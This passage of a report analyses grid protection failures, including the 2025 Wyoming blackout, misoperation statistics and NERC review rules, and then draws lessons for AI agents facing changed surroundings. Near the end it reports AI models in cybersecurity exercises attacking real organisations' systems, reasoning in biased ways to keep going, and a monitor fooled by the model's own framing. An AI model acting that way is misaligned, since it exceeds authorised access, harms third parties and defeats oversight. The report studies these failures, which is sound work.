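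Even the 450 kV figure was far too optimistic, because the limits on reactive power were missing or had no effect for 43 per cent of the generating units in the model. The simulated generators could therefore supply more reactive power than the real ones. Planners' models of Idaho had a similar flaw in 1996, because they left out the limiters on generators' field current. Correct alarms would have revealed the problem on 13 November, but PacifiCorp might still have underestimated how much wind generation it needed to cut.

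### Three control rooms with different assumptions

RC West and its neighbour, SPP West (SPP), were analysing the same grid with their own models.

| Control room | The Aeolus RAS in its analysis | Result for the loss of the Aeolus–Clover line |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | Deliberately disarmed | No violations shown, because of faulty alarms and generator data |
| RC West | Tripped no generation, but staff did not know it was disarmed | Severe low voltage, and in the last scan no solution at all |
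| SPP | Assumed to be available | No problem, with the RAS tripping wind generation |

RC West's analysis was the only one that gave a warning. In the first scan after the setpoint change, it showed that losing the line would drop voltage at Anticline well below the emergency limit. Staff noticed that the RAS was not tripping any generation in the results, but had no reason to think it was disarmed. PacifiCorp had not phoned them about the setpoint change, and the outage notes did not mention it. The only sign was that a small white box on a display changed from solid to empty, without an alarm.

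They also had reason to distrust the warning. In the previous two months, RC West's software had failed to solve contingencies in this area about 64 times. Engineers had solved those cases offline and found no danger. An engineer now got the new case to solve offline too, but was not satisfied with the answer and planned to investigate further.

At 12:20 RC West phoned PacifiCorp. They discussed the telecommunications failure, and PacifiCorp said it still planned to open the line soon. RC West did not intend the call as approval and expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation first, but PacifiCorp understood from the earlier conversation that no reduction was necessary. The two organizations did not speak again before the switching.

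Opening a line on purpose has the same effect on power flow as losing it, so PacifiCorp was about to cause the contingency that RC West's software had flagged.

### Six seconds

The operator opened the breaker at Aeolus at 12:43:34.460. The remaining lines could not supply enough reactive power for the power flowing through them, and voltage at Aeolus fell from normal to 138 kV, or 28 per cent of nominal, in about a third of a second. A distance relay then opened the Aeolus–Anticline line.

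Over the next quarter of a second, distance relays opened six 230 kV and seven 115 kV lines. All of them tripped on Zone 1, the setting that acts without deliberate delay when the apparent impedance is very small. The relays were responding to low voltage rather than a short circuit, as relays around Boise did in 1996, but WECC and NERC classify all the trips as correct.

Northeast Wyoming and part of western South Dakota were now an island with about 4,500 MW of generation and only 1,000 MW of demand. Generators sped up, and frequency at the Dave Johnston coal plant reached 62.76 Hz, which tripped its units. Underfrequency load shedding then disconnected about 212 MW, so frequency must have fallen steeply after the units tripped. The island then collapsed before any operator had time to intervene.

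In total, the disturbance disconnected 33 transmission lines, 4,853 MW of generation and about 1,120 MW of demand.

| Area | Demand lost (MW) | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | 411 | 53,724 |
| Black Hills Energy | 538 | 154,393 |
| Tri-State | 7 | 1,900 |
| Other utilities in the federal agency's area | About 164 | About 47,000 |

The rest of the western grid lost about 20 per cent more supply than it is designed to withstand losing. Its frequency fell to 59.758 Hz, still more than 0.25 Hz above the first stage of load shedding there, and returned to 60 Hz in about six minutes. Generators and batteries responded about twice as strongly as the rules required, and WECC believes that the large battery fleet helped stop the fall. English and Park (2026), in *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Generation Data Collection Efforts*, called the rate of frequency change unprecedented for the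 western grid.

### Restoration by operators who could not see the whole outage

PacifiCorp reclosed the Aeolus–Anticline line three minutes after the disturbance began. Few customers were connected, so the line carried almost no power, and voltage at Anticline rose to 587 kV. As operators tried to restore other equipment, the high voltage tripped it.

At 13:00 PacifiCorp re-energised Black Hills Energy's northern network without realising it or warning Black Hills. Black Hills did not notice immediately, because its displays showed a line as in service whenever the breakers were closed, even if the line was dead, and a backlog of alarms hid the change. The network lost power again at 14:18, and PacifiCorp re-energised it six minutes later, again without warning.

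One of these restorations wrecked a generator at Dave Johnston. The turbine of Unit 4 had shut down, but the generator was still connected to the station's busbar. A reverse-power relay was supposed to disconnect it when power began to flow into it from the grid. But the busbar was dead, and when its voltage returned, it was too low for the relay to detect the reverse flow. By the time PacifiCorp restored a line to the station at 13:07, the generator had slowed from 3,600 revolutions a minute to about three. The grid drove it as a motor for two minutes before another relay tripped it. Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* that the unit was still out of service in July 2026, leaving the utility to replace about 300 MW.

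RC West was missing data from the federal agency's area until 13:24, so it underestimated the outage and did not start its restoration plan. Work went more smoothly after SPP opened a joint conference call at 14:16. Most customers had power again within seven to nine and a half hours, though some industrial sites were without it for longer. Hospitals ran on emergency generators, and a power surge started at least seven fires in Sheridan County, according to Cowboy State Daily's *It Could Take Months To Pinpoint What Caused Massive Power Outage* (2025).

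### What the investigation says about the scheme's role

According to WECC and NERC, the RAS failed to trip any generation because its setpoint had been raised. They also write that the change left the grid insecure under the n-1 rule. Their list of contributing factors includes a company policy that "circumvented RAS tripping" to avoid manual resets. WECC's June presentation and its August briefing to a regional advisory body, WIRAB (2026), give shorter lists that omit this policy.

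WECC and NERC do not say whether the original setpoint would have prevented the collapse, reduced it or made no difference, and they do not report a simulation of the afternoon with the scheme armed. SPP's analysis found a stable outcome with the RAS tripping wind farms, but WECC and NERC mention it only to explain why SPP saw no danger.

WECC and NERC did not identify wind generation as a contributing factor. Wind and solar plants and batteries tripped appropriately for the extreme voltage and frequency. The amount of power on the lines still mattered, whatever its source, because the available reactive power could not support that much flow once the Clover line was open.

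### Recommendations and PacifiCorp's response

In its list of lessons, PacifiCorp commits to reviewing its schemes to "eliminate reliance on manually raising arming limits". It also commits to running offline studies shortly before any planned switching on critical lines, holding engineering reviews when conditions differ materially from the plan, setting rules for switching when modelling tools are impaired, correcting the generator data, and checking alarm settings regularly. WECC and NERC do not say how many of these commitments PacifiCorp has carried out.

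RC West plans to have certain changes in RAS status trigger a top-priority alarm, and to study requested changes before they take effect. It also intends to have a process for declaring the grid insecure and starting to reduce the risk if it cannot resolve a failed contingency calculation within 15 minutes. SPP wants live data on the Aeolus scheme's arming thresholds and a tool that shows how much power the grid can carry with the scheme active and with it disabled.

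WECC and NERC similarly recommend that utilities model any change in RAS status consistently, check online results with a second tool, and make conservative decisions when results conflict. A conservative decision at 12:20 would have been to postpone the switching until RC West's engineer finished investigating.

The investigation was not a compliance review, but WECC said its oversight team would probably examine the event. In July 2026 Wyoming's utility regulator called PacifiCorp's local subsidiary, Rocky Mountain Power, to a hearing on the findings. WECC planned to visit PacifiCorp and the coordinators in late 2026 to see what they had improved.

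## How often protection operates wrongly and what the rules require

Famous blackouts are a poor sample of how grid protection behaves, because investigators write long reports only about disturbances that spread. North American owners of protection systems also report everyday failures to operate as intended, officially called misoperations. These reports show that ordinary relays usually work, but they provide much less information about remedial action schemes (RAS).

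### Misoperation rates

NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of times protection operated. In the last quarter of 2025, owners on the western grid reported 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). The rate was 4.3 per cent.

WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a 2024 misoperation rate of 4.55 per cent in the West, the lowest in five years. At that rate, the region's 214 misoperations imply about 4,700 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a 2024 rate of nearly 6 per cent in the area of MRO, another of NERC's regional bodies, and projects a similar rate for 2025. In ReliabilityFirst's region, annual misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, according to its *2025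 Misoperation Assessment* (2025).

The misoperation rate depends on the weather as well as on the protection. Lightning and falling branches cause faults that relays clear correctly, so a stormy season adds operations and lowers the rate. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when protection operates less often. The calculation also leaves out the times a relay correctly does not trip. If a relay does not trip for a hundred faults on neighbouring lines but wrongly trips for the next one, only the misoperation counts.

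Misoperations are much more common in the disturbances that NERC classes as events. NERC reported 60 transmission-related events in 2024, of which 34 (57 per cent) involved misoperations, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026). In 2023 the figure was 46 of 70 (66 per cent). These shares are compatible with a misoperation rate of about 5 per cent, because a fault that relays clear correctly usually does not become an event. Most misoperations probably do not become events either. The western and ReliabilityFirst regions alone had 347 misoperations in 2024, about ten times the number of events involving misoperations on the whole continent.

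According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC's 2026 State of Reliability report concluded that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but that its margin for error was shrinking.

The leading causes of misoperations differ by region. In the West, incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of misoperations in 2024 and failed relays caused 14 per cent. In ReliabilityFirst's area, relay failures were the most common cause, followed by incorrect settings. The table groups all the reported causes.

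| Cause | Western grid, 2024 | ReliabilityFirst area, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People: wrong settings, logic or design, or errors left behind after work | 57% | 39% |
| Equipment: failed relays, communications, measuring circuits or control power | 32% | 44% |
| Other or unknown | 11% | 17% |

Misoperations from incorrect settings in the West rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, even though the overall misoperation rate fell. WECC suggests that engineers may be unfamiliar with configuring new digital relays, and that utilities are losing experienced staff. ReliabilityFirst is particularly concerned about misoperations with unknown causes, because a problem that nobody has found can easily recur.

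### Why unnecessary trips outnumber failures to trip

WECC breaks down the 2024 misoperations from three groups of causes by type of error. Together, these groups account for 150 of the year's 214 misoperations.

| Cause | Unnecessary trip during a fault | Unnecessary trip without a fault | Failed or slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, logic and design | 70 | 25 | 9 |
| Failed relays | 5 | 25 | 0 |
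| Failed communications | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 62 | 9 |

Unnecessary trips make up 94 per cent of these misoperations. WECC attributes the imbalance in settings errors to a general preference for dependability (acting when needed) over security (not acting when not needed). An unnecessary trip disconnects a healthy line, often briefly, whereas a failure to trip leaves a short circuit in place. The short circuit can destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, and relays further away then have to disconnect a larger area.

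Duplicate protection also skews the count toward unnecessary trips, because an error in either relay can cause one, but both must fail before a fault goes uncleared. The official definition adds to this skew by excluding failures that another layer of protection covers. Relays also have more opportunities to trip wrongly than to miss a fault, because a fault on one line sends abnormal current through many nearby lines, whose relays must not trip.

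Failed or slow trips during a fault are the rarer error, but they can be more serious. NERC now gives each misoperation an impact score of up to 1, based on voltage, equipment, cause and type of error. In one of the worst misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's area in 2024, which scored 0.94, protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of a mistake staff had left behind after earlier work. In the last quarter of 2025, six of the West's 53 misoperations were failed or slow trips during a fault. WECC considered that number unusually high and intended to look into it.

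### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a defect that has no effect until another event exposes it. In 1996, for example, the LaGrande relay had a corroded connection that a test in March had not revealed.

The western figures suggest that wrong settings often stay hidden in this way, whereas failed hardware more often comes to light without a fault. Three quarters of the misoperations from settings, logic and design occurred during a fault, but 25 of the 30 from failed relays occurred without one. A broken component can trip a line when there is no fault, while a threshold set slightly too low may have no effect for years, until a nearby fault pushes the current past it.

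Wiring errors can also leave hidden defects. Current transformers scale a line's current down to a level a relay can measure. Crews sometimes wire them with the wrong ratio or reversed polarity, and such wiring errors were the largest source of mistakes left behind after work in every year from 2020 to 2024. Technicians can catch some of these errors by comparing the relay's readings with the actual load before they leave. WECC recommends such checks. It also recommends examining every layer of protection after each operation, even a successful one, because a backup may have worked in place of a defective part.

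Hidden failures undermine the assumption that outages are independent. Suppose a line has a fault on 1 day in 100, and a healthy line beside it trips by mistake on 1 day in 1,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 1 day in 100,000. But if the second line's relay has a defect that trips it whenever the first line has a fault, they coincide on 1 day in 100. Planning for the loss of any one element does not cover the loss of both lines. Of the 150 misoperations in the table, 79 disconnected healthy equipment during a fault elsewhere on the grid.

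### What the counts leave out

The reporting rules exclude some errors, so a wrong operation does not count as a misoperation if staff are still on site working on the protection. Events also have reporting thresholds. Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, tracked 24 oscillation events at solar, wind and battery plants in 2025, and none met the reporting criteria.

Misoperation figures can entirely omit design mismatches, in which protection follows its design but the action is wrong for the conditions. WECC and NERC classify the 14 line trips that formed the Wyoming island as correct, and counting them that way would have slightly lowered the misoperation rate. The Wyoming disturbance took place in the last quarter of 2025. WECC rated that quarter's misoperation figures as favourable, but its indicator for the severity of events turned red, with the highest total on the chart.

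There are even fewer statistics on RAS, because the misoperation rate does not cover them. Owners must analyse each operation of a scheme and each failure to operate when expected, but they must send the results to their reliability coordinator only if they find a deficiency. The coordinator's database describes each scheme's purpose and actions, but it does not have to record how often the scheme has succeeded, failed or operated unnecessarily.

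Even complete records would support only weak conclusions about most schemes, because many rarely operate. If a scheme has worked correctly all 20 times it was needed, its true chance of failure could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1 per cent would take 299 successes in a row. Surveys can pool data from many schemes, but NERC describes each RAS as unique and custom-built, so an average may not apply to any particular one. The average would also reflect past conditions, whereas a mismatch often appears in new ones.

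### The North American standard

The main safeguard for these schemes is therefore review, but the rules for it took years to become enforceable. NERC's first version of the standard, PRC-012, dates from 2005. Related standards from the same period would have required regional organisations to assess schemes at least every five years, but NERC had not submitted the regional procedures for these assessments, according to FERC (2020). Henneberg and Erwin write that this made the standards unenforceable, although FERC did approve other standards that applied to the schemes' owners. The five-year assessment was still unenforceable when southern California lost power in 2011.

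FERC approved PRC-012-2, which appears to be the current version, in September 2017. NERC assigns the review of a new scheme to the reliability coordinator, which has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than others to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator has four months to finish the review, unless the parties agree otherwise, and the owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service. Planners then re-evaluate the scheme at least once every five years.

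The next table compares the requirements with the six cases. The standard did not apply to most of them, because they happened before it took effect or in other countries, so the entries are judgements about what the same rules might have achieved.

| Requirement | Problem it might have caught | Problem it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service | The San Onofre scheme, which its owner never submitted for review | The raised setpoint in Wyoming |
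| One failed component must not stop the scheme from doing its job | None of the six | Wyoming, where staff had disarmed a working scheme |
| One faulty component must not make the scheme destabilise the grid | The San Onofre scheme, whose false operation could have collapsed San Diego's voltage | Australia in 2018, where all the readings could be correct |
| No adverse interaction with other schemes, protection or controls | The S Line and San Onofre schemes | Any interaction that planners did not think to simulate |
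| Re-evaluation at least every five years | The S Line scheme, whose original purposes had gone | Idaho in 1996, unless planners had modelled that summer's flows |
| Functional test at least every six years | None of the six | Schemes that worked as designed, as in 1996, 2011 and 2018 |

The standard would not have covered much of what went wrong in Britain in 2019 or in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Those failures mainly involved the protection of individual plants and underfrequency load shedding, which NERC regulates separately.

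Owners can meet the two single-component rules in more than one way. Instead of installing duplicate equipment, they may design a scheme to disconnect more than necessary, as long as the excess does no harm. NERC warns that this margin can disappear as demand grows or the network changes. The rule on false operation covers only the malfunction of one component, and owners can meet it with voting, which keeps that malfunction from triggering the scheme. Neither rule covers the case where every component works but the scheme is based on a wrong assumption.

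The requirement to re-evaluate schemes comes closest to addressing mismatches. Planners must confirm that a scheme still handles the conditions it was designed for and does not interact badly with other protection and controls. The Australian scheme would probably have passed the first check, because it was suited to a failure of the local lines. The second check could have revealed its flaw only if planners had simulated the distant loss of Queensland with a realistic response from the Hornsdale battery. The standard does not list the disturbances they must simulate.

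The grid can also change a lot in five years. The American Public Power Association reports that data centre customers twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025. A scheme designed before such loads existed might not be re-evaluated for years. Planners may re-evaluate a scheme sooner if the grid changes materially, but someone first has to recognise that the change affects that scheme.

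Schemes classed as "limited impact" get lighter treatment because they supposedly can do only limited harm. Owners need to test them only every twelve years, and the single-component rules do not apply. PRC-012-2 automatically gave this status to existing schemes that WECC had reviewed and classed as local, the category that had included the S Line RAS. By 2013, WECC's criteria for that category considered only the effects of a scheme failing to operate, but the S Line RAS had done its damage by operating. NERC's definition of limited impact covers both kinds of error, and planners must check at least every five years whether a scheme still meets it. A thorough check would probably have removed the S Line RAS from the limited-impact category, though possibly not until the first evaluation was due.

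Functional tests can find hidden failures inside a scheme. Suppose a defect that disables a scheme arises, on average, once in 100 years and remains until the next test. With a test every six years, the defect would go unnoticed for about three years on average, and the scheme would be unavailable about 3 per cent of the time. Testing every twelve years would roughly double both figures. NERC chose these intervals as a compromise between the cost of testing and the harm an undiscovered defect could do.

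After a scheme operates, its owner has 120 days to analyse what happened, and up to six months after reporting a deficiency to submit a plan for correcting it. Ordinary misoperations must also be investigated within 120 days. Under these rules, an investigation of the false trip of December 1994 would have been due by the spring of 1995, more than a year before the breakup of July 1996. But no such deadline could have prevented the repeat on 3 July, a day after the first event. ReliabilityFirst warns that utilities still tend to re-energise equipment quickly to restore power before finding out why it tripped, which can lead to repeat misoperations.

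The Wyoming case shows a more specific gap. A scheme needs a new review after a functional modification, which includes changes to its logic, its actions or the conditions it monitors. Changing only its pickup level, the value at which it arms or acts, does not count. NERC's examples are small adjustments, such as lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW after an assessment, but its wording does not limit the size of the change. PacifiCorp's much larger change effectively switched the scheme off, yet it would probably have needed no review under this rule.

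A reviewer might still have caught the practice earlier. Because the checklist for a new or modified scheme covers whether the arming procedure is clear and suitable for reliable operation, a coordinator could have questioned the manual that allowed staff to raise the setpoint. Once a scheme is running, NERC recommends that control-room displays show at least whether it is in service and available. A scheme that arms automatically can be in service and available but unarmed, and NERC's list does not expressly include a separate display of arming status.

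## Unforeseen conditions and interacting controls: what carries over to AI agents

To find a design mismatch before it does harm, a reviewer has to know which assumption to question. In each of the six cases, the automation measured a few quantities, and its designers had decided in advance what the readings meant and which action would help. The table lists those assumptions for eight schemes or groups of relays.

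| Case | Measurement | Inference built into the design | What had changed | What the response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 1996: Jim Bridger RAS | Loss of lines leaving the power station | The remaining lines cannot carry the station's full output | Unusual summer flows had left Boise short of reactive power | The grid could replace 1,040 MW and deliver it to Idaho |
| Southern California, 2011: S Line RAS | Flow on one line | A transformer at El Centro is close to overload | El Centro had a second transformer, and the other routes into the area had just opened | Power would arrive by another route |
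| Southern California, 2011: San Onofre scheme | Total current on five lines | Trouble in the south threatens the rest of the grid | Unclear, because its owner had not studied the scheme's effects | Cutting off San Diego would be the smaller loss |
| Australia, 2018: separation scheme at Heywood | Two power flows and the frequency | The lines to Moorabool have opened | South Australia had a fast battery, and other states' generators responded less to frequency | South Australia was short of power |
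| Great Britain, 2019: loss-of-mains relays | Fast change in frequency, or a jump in voltage angle | The generator is in a small island | Thousands of megawatts of small generators had such relays | Losing one small generator would not matter |
| Great Britain, 2019: load shedding | Frequency | Demand exceeds generation | Generators had connected to the feeders | Opening a feeder would reduce the shortage |
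| Spain and Portugal, 2025: load shedding | Frequency | Demand exceeds generation | Lines were lightly loaded and voltage was high | The grid could tolerate a further rise in voltage |
| Wyoming, 2025: Aeolus RAS | Flow, compared with an arming setpoint | Below the setpoint, losing the line does no harm | Staff had raised the setpoint above the flow | Doing nothing was safe |

Some of the inferences were wrong. The transformer at El Centro was not close to overload, the lines to Moorabool had not opened, and Britain's small generators were not in islands. But two lines from Jim Bridger had opened in 1996, and demand did exceed generation when load shedding began in Britain and Spain. In those cases the mistaken assumption was about the action's effect, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

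### New readings and familiar readings with a new meaning

Distribution shift between preparation and use covers two problems that call for different remedies.

Sometimes individual readings are new. Instruments in Spain recorded up to 485 kV on a 400 kV grid, and in 2011 the load on IID's transformers exceeded the range of its meters. A simple monitor can flag such readings by comparing them with past ones, even if nobody knows the cause. New combinations of ordinary readings are harder to spot. In July 1996 every major path was within its limit, and only the pattern of flows was new. Ten quantities that can each be low, medium or high have 59,049 combinations, so most may never have occurred even on a healthy grid.

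At other times the inputs are familiar but have a different cause. A fall in frequency and a rise in the flow at Heywood had once indicated a local separation, but in 2018 they resulted from the loss of the connection to Queensland. A monitor that checks only for unusual readings can miss this, because each reading may be well within its normal range.

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each set of readings x occurs. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of each grid state y given those readings. The effect of an action can change similarly. For example, opening a British feeder had a different effect after solar farms connected to it.

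More data can help with new inputs if it includes the missing conditions, but data from the old grid can worsen errors caused by a change in what familiar inputs mean. For example, ten more years of feeder records from before the solar farms were built would only have made planners more confident in an outdated estimate of how much load shedding would help.

### How look-alike events make a trigger less reliable

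A trigger can also lose reliability without any change in how it responds to each kind of event. Take a scheme that should operate when its region separates from the grid, but that distant disturbances sometimes set off. If S is a genuine separation, D a distant disturbance and T an operation of the scheme, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an operation was justified:

P(S | T) = P(T | S) P(S) / [P(T | S) P(S) + P(T | D) P(D)]

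The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the scheme operates in 90 per cent of separations and 2 per cent of disturbances, and that 10 separations and 50 disturbances occur in a decade. On average, it operates correctly nine times and wrongly once, so 90 per cent of its operations are justified. The table shows what happens as conditions change.

| Conditions over a decade | Separations | Disturbances | Share of disturbances that set off the scheme | Correct operations | Wrong operations | Operations that are justified |
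|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When designed | 10 | 50 | 2% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Disturbances become ten times as common | 10 | 500 | 2% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| They also resemble separations more closely | 10 | 500 | 10% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The scheme is the same in the first two rows and would pass the same functional test with the same score, but in the second row more than half of its operations are mistakes. The third row adds a change like the one in South Australia, where a fast battery made the response to a distant loss look more like a local separation.

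Operating can be worthwhile even when it is probably a mistake. If a needless operation does harm F and a missed separation does harm M, operating reduces expected harm whenever P(S | T) is greater than F / (F + M). The threshold is about 9 per cent if a missed separation is ten times as bad as a needless operation, so the scheme is worth keeping even in the third row. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the scheme already does more harm than good in the second row.

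Adding another condition helps only if look-alike events rarely meet it. With a second, independent detector that has the same error rates, 98 per cent of operations in the second row would be justified, but the scheme would detect about eight separations instead of nine. The gain disappears if the same disturbances falsely trigger both detectors, and the loss of Queensland met all three of the Australian scheme's conditions.

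Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the second row, the scheme responds correctly to 499 of the 510 events, or 97.8 per cent, but a scheme that never operated would score 98.0 per cent. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) warn that models trained to recognise faults can also score well by always predicting the most common class. Of the 119 studies they reviewed, 23.5 per cent reported no measure of performance beyond general statements about accuracy.

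### AI agents in changed surroundings

An AI agent working on a computer also relies on unstated assumptions, for example that it can write to a folder or that a command behaves in the usual way. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one of these assumptions stops being true. The researchers started from computing tasks that a capable model, GPT-5.5, had solved. They used GPT-5.5 to identify the assumptions behind its solutions and to alter the computer so that one assumption was false, for instance by making a folder read-only. The instructions and the success test stayed the same, and nobody told the agents about the change. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed and GPT-5.5 could still succeed another way.

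They then gave seven models five attempts at each version of every task. These are the success rates on the largest of their three test sets, which had 140 task pairs.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
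| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

Average success fell by about 31 percentage points on this set, and by 26 and 16.5 points on the other two. Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict performance on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini led Kimi-2.6 by about two points on the original tasks but trailed it by 13 points on the altered ones.

The agents usually came across evidence of the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. When the instructions disclosed the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models recovered 72 per cent of the lost success on average. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what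 had changed, but some remained even when the agents knew.

Singh and colleagues picked changes that would break a known solution, so these figures do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Their method may also favour GPT-5.5, which built the altered tasks, had to be able to solve them, and judged how the agents handled them. However, each task contained only one deliberate change, while real environments can change in several ways at once.

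Ordinary training did not close the gap. Training on thousands of unaltered tasks raised a small model's success rate on unaltered tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent, but on altered tasks only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, success on new altered tasks reached 28 to 30 per cent, with almost no loss on unaltered ones. Adding altered tasks resembles studying more conditions to widen the range a grid scheme is designed to handle, and it has a similar limit. On a separate and harder set of altered tasks, the same change in training raised success only from 2.7 to at most 5.0 per cent.

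Other work also finds that agents do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied users' requests, the available actions, the information returned and the subject area. Performance fell by differing amounts, whether the agents had learned from worked examples or by trial and error. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a clear gap between five models' ordinary problem-solving and their performance on a puzzle that imitates the disorder of real use.

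### When the real internet looked like an exercise

A false premise about the surroundings also contributed to four incidents that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed in September 2026. Its models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems. A real-looking company website would be part of the game in a properly isolated exercise, but here it meant that the model had left the exercise.

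One model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was connected to a replica of the entire internet, although most of the evidence it had found suggested the internet was real. It later recognised the mistake and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

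Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The model rarely checked this assumption. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The researchers showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to treat them as signs of a real system. The outputs were therefore good enough evidence that the system was real, but the model discounted them when it saw them in context.

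Starting with a strong belief in the simulation was reasonable, since the instructions described one. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how long that belief should last. Suppose the initial odds are 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each observation is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three independent observations bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes the real internet roughly ten times as likely. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which was plenty of time for more than four observations.

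Mistaken belief explains only part of the incidents, however. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it revised this account and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. A relay has no comparable bias because it has no task to finish that could influence how it interprets its measurements.

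The model's false premise could also mislead its monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's interpretation of its situation gives little independent protection.

### When other automation causes the shift

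In several of the grid cases, the unfamiliar conditions came from other controls that were working as intended, such as the battery in South Australia and the S Line scheme in California.

Tests of single devices miss this because they hold the surroundings fixed. A technician can test an overvoltage relay by connecting it to a test set, raising the voltage and checking that the relay trips at the right value. The test set's voltage does not rise when the relay trips, but the Spanish grid's voltage did, because each trip disconnected a plant that had been absorbing reactive power.

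A simple model shows how much this missing link matters. Suppose each trip causes m further trips on average. If m is less than 1, one initial trip leads to an average of 1 / (1 − m) trips in total, including the first. That is two trips when m is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the cascade can keep growing until no plants are left to trip. The value of m depends on how close the neighbouring plants are to their limits and how strongly each trip affects them, and a test of one relay measures neither. Every relay can therefore pass its test while a small change in the grid raises m from 0.9 to above 1.

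In a 2023 article on preventing blackouts, Imai, Novosel and colleagues note that installing one scheme affects others, and they advise designers to consider what would happen if a scheme operated in the wrong conditions. Doing this thoroughly is a large task, because the 282 remedial action schemes counted in western North America around 2016 form 39,621 pairs, before accounting for the order in which they might operate or the state of the grid. Most of these pairs probably can't affect each other, but planners can exclude them only if they know how far each scheme's effects reach.

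Research on groups of AI agents describes the same weakness in testing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two effects of interaction: it changes how often existing failures occur, and it creates new failures that involve several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the weakness the "single-agent evaluation gap" and considers it most likely where agents interact over many rounds and adapt to one another. It also warns that when a task is split among agents, there may be no single record from which to reconstruct what went wrong.

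*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety tests of individual agents cannot predict the behaviour of a group. The grid cases support this but also suggest that a joint test can predict some interactions. Once investigators of the 2011 blackout modelled the S Line and San Onofre schemes together, they could calculate how the first affected the second. Such a test works only if the model represents all the relevant controls accurately, which the standard model of San Diego's island did not.

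Agents can also fail together without influencing one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents built on the same underlying model, or using the same tools, may make the same mistake at the same time. Britain's small generators and commuter trains failed this way in 2019. Having several copies of one model vote would give little protection against a mistake they share, as with Jim Bridger's voting controllers.

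The evidence on interaction is much stronger for grids than for AI agents. Grid investigators have synchronised recordings of real cascades, while the safety report describes evidence of correlated failures among deployed AI agents as limited. Anthropic's four incidents do not add to that evidence, because each involved a single model working alone.

### Where the analogy fails

A grid scheme has fixed logic that engineers can read. After a wrong operation, they can trace which input crossed which threshold, and the same inputs will normally produce the same result. But an agent may act differently when restarted from the same point, as Anthropic's research model did. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a grid scheme.

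Misoperation and design mismatch are also harder to tell apart in an agent. Because the Australian scheme's three conditions and their thresholds were in writing, investigators could establish that it operated as designed. An agent has no written specification of the correct action in every situation, and its training examples do not define the range of conditions it was designed to handle. After a failure, developers may be unable to tell whether the agent met a condition outside its training or handled a familiar one badly.

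Agents also have far more ways to act than a protection scheme does. The scheme at Heywood could separate South Australia or do nothing. An agent with access to a computer can write its own programs, and one with internet access can also create accounts and contact other systems. A reviewer can list everything a separation scheme might do wrong, but not everything such an agent might.

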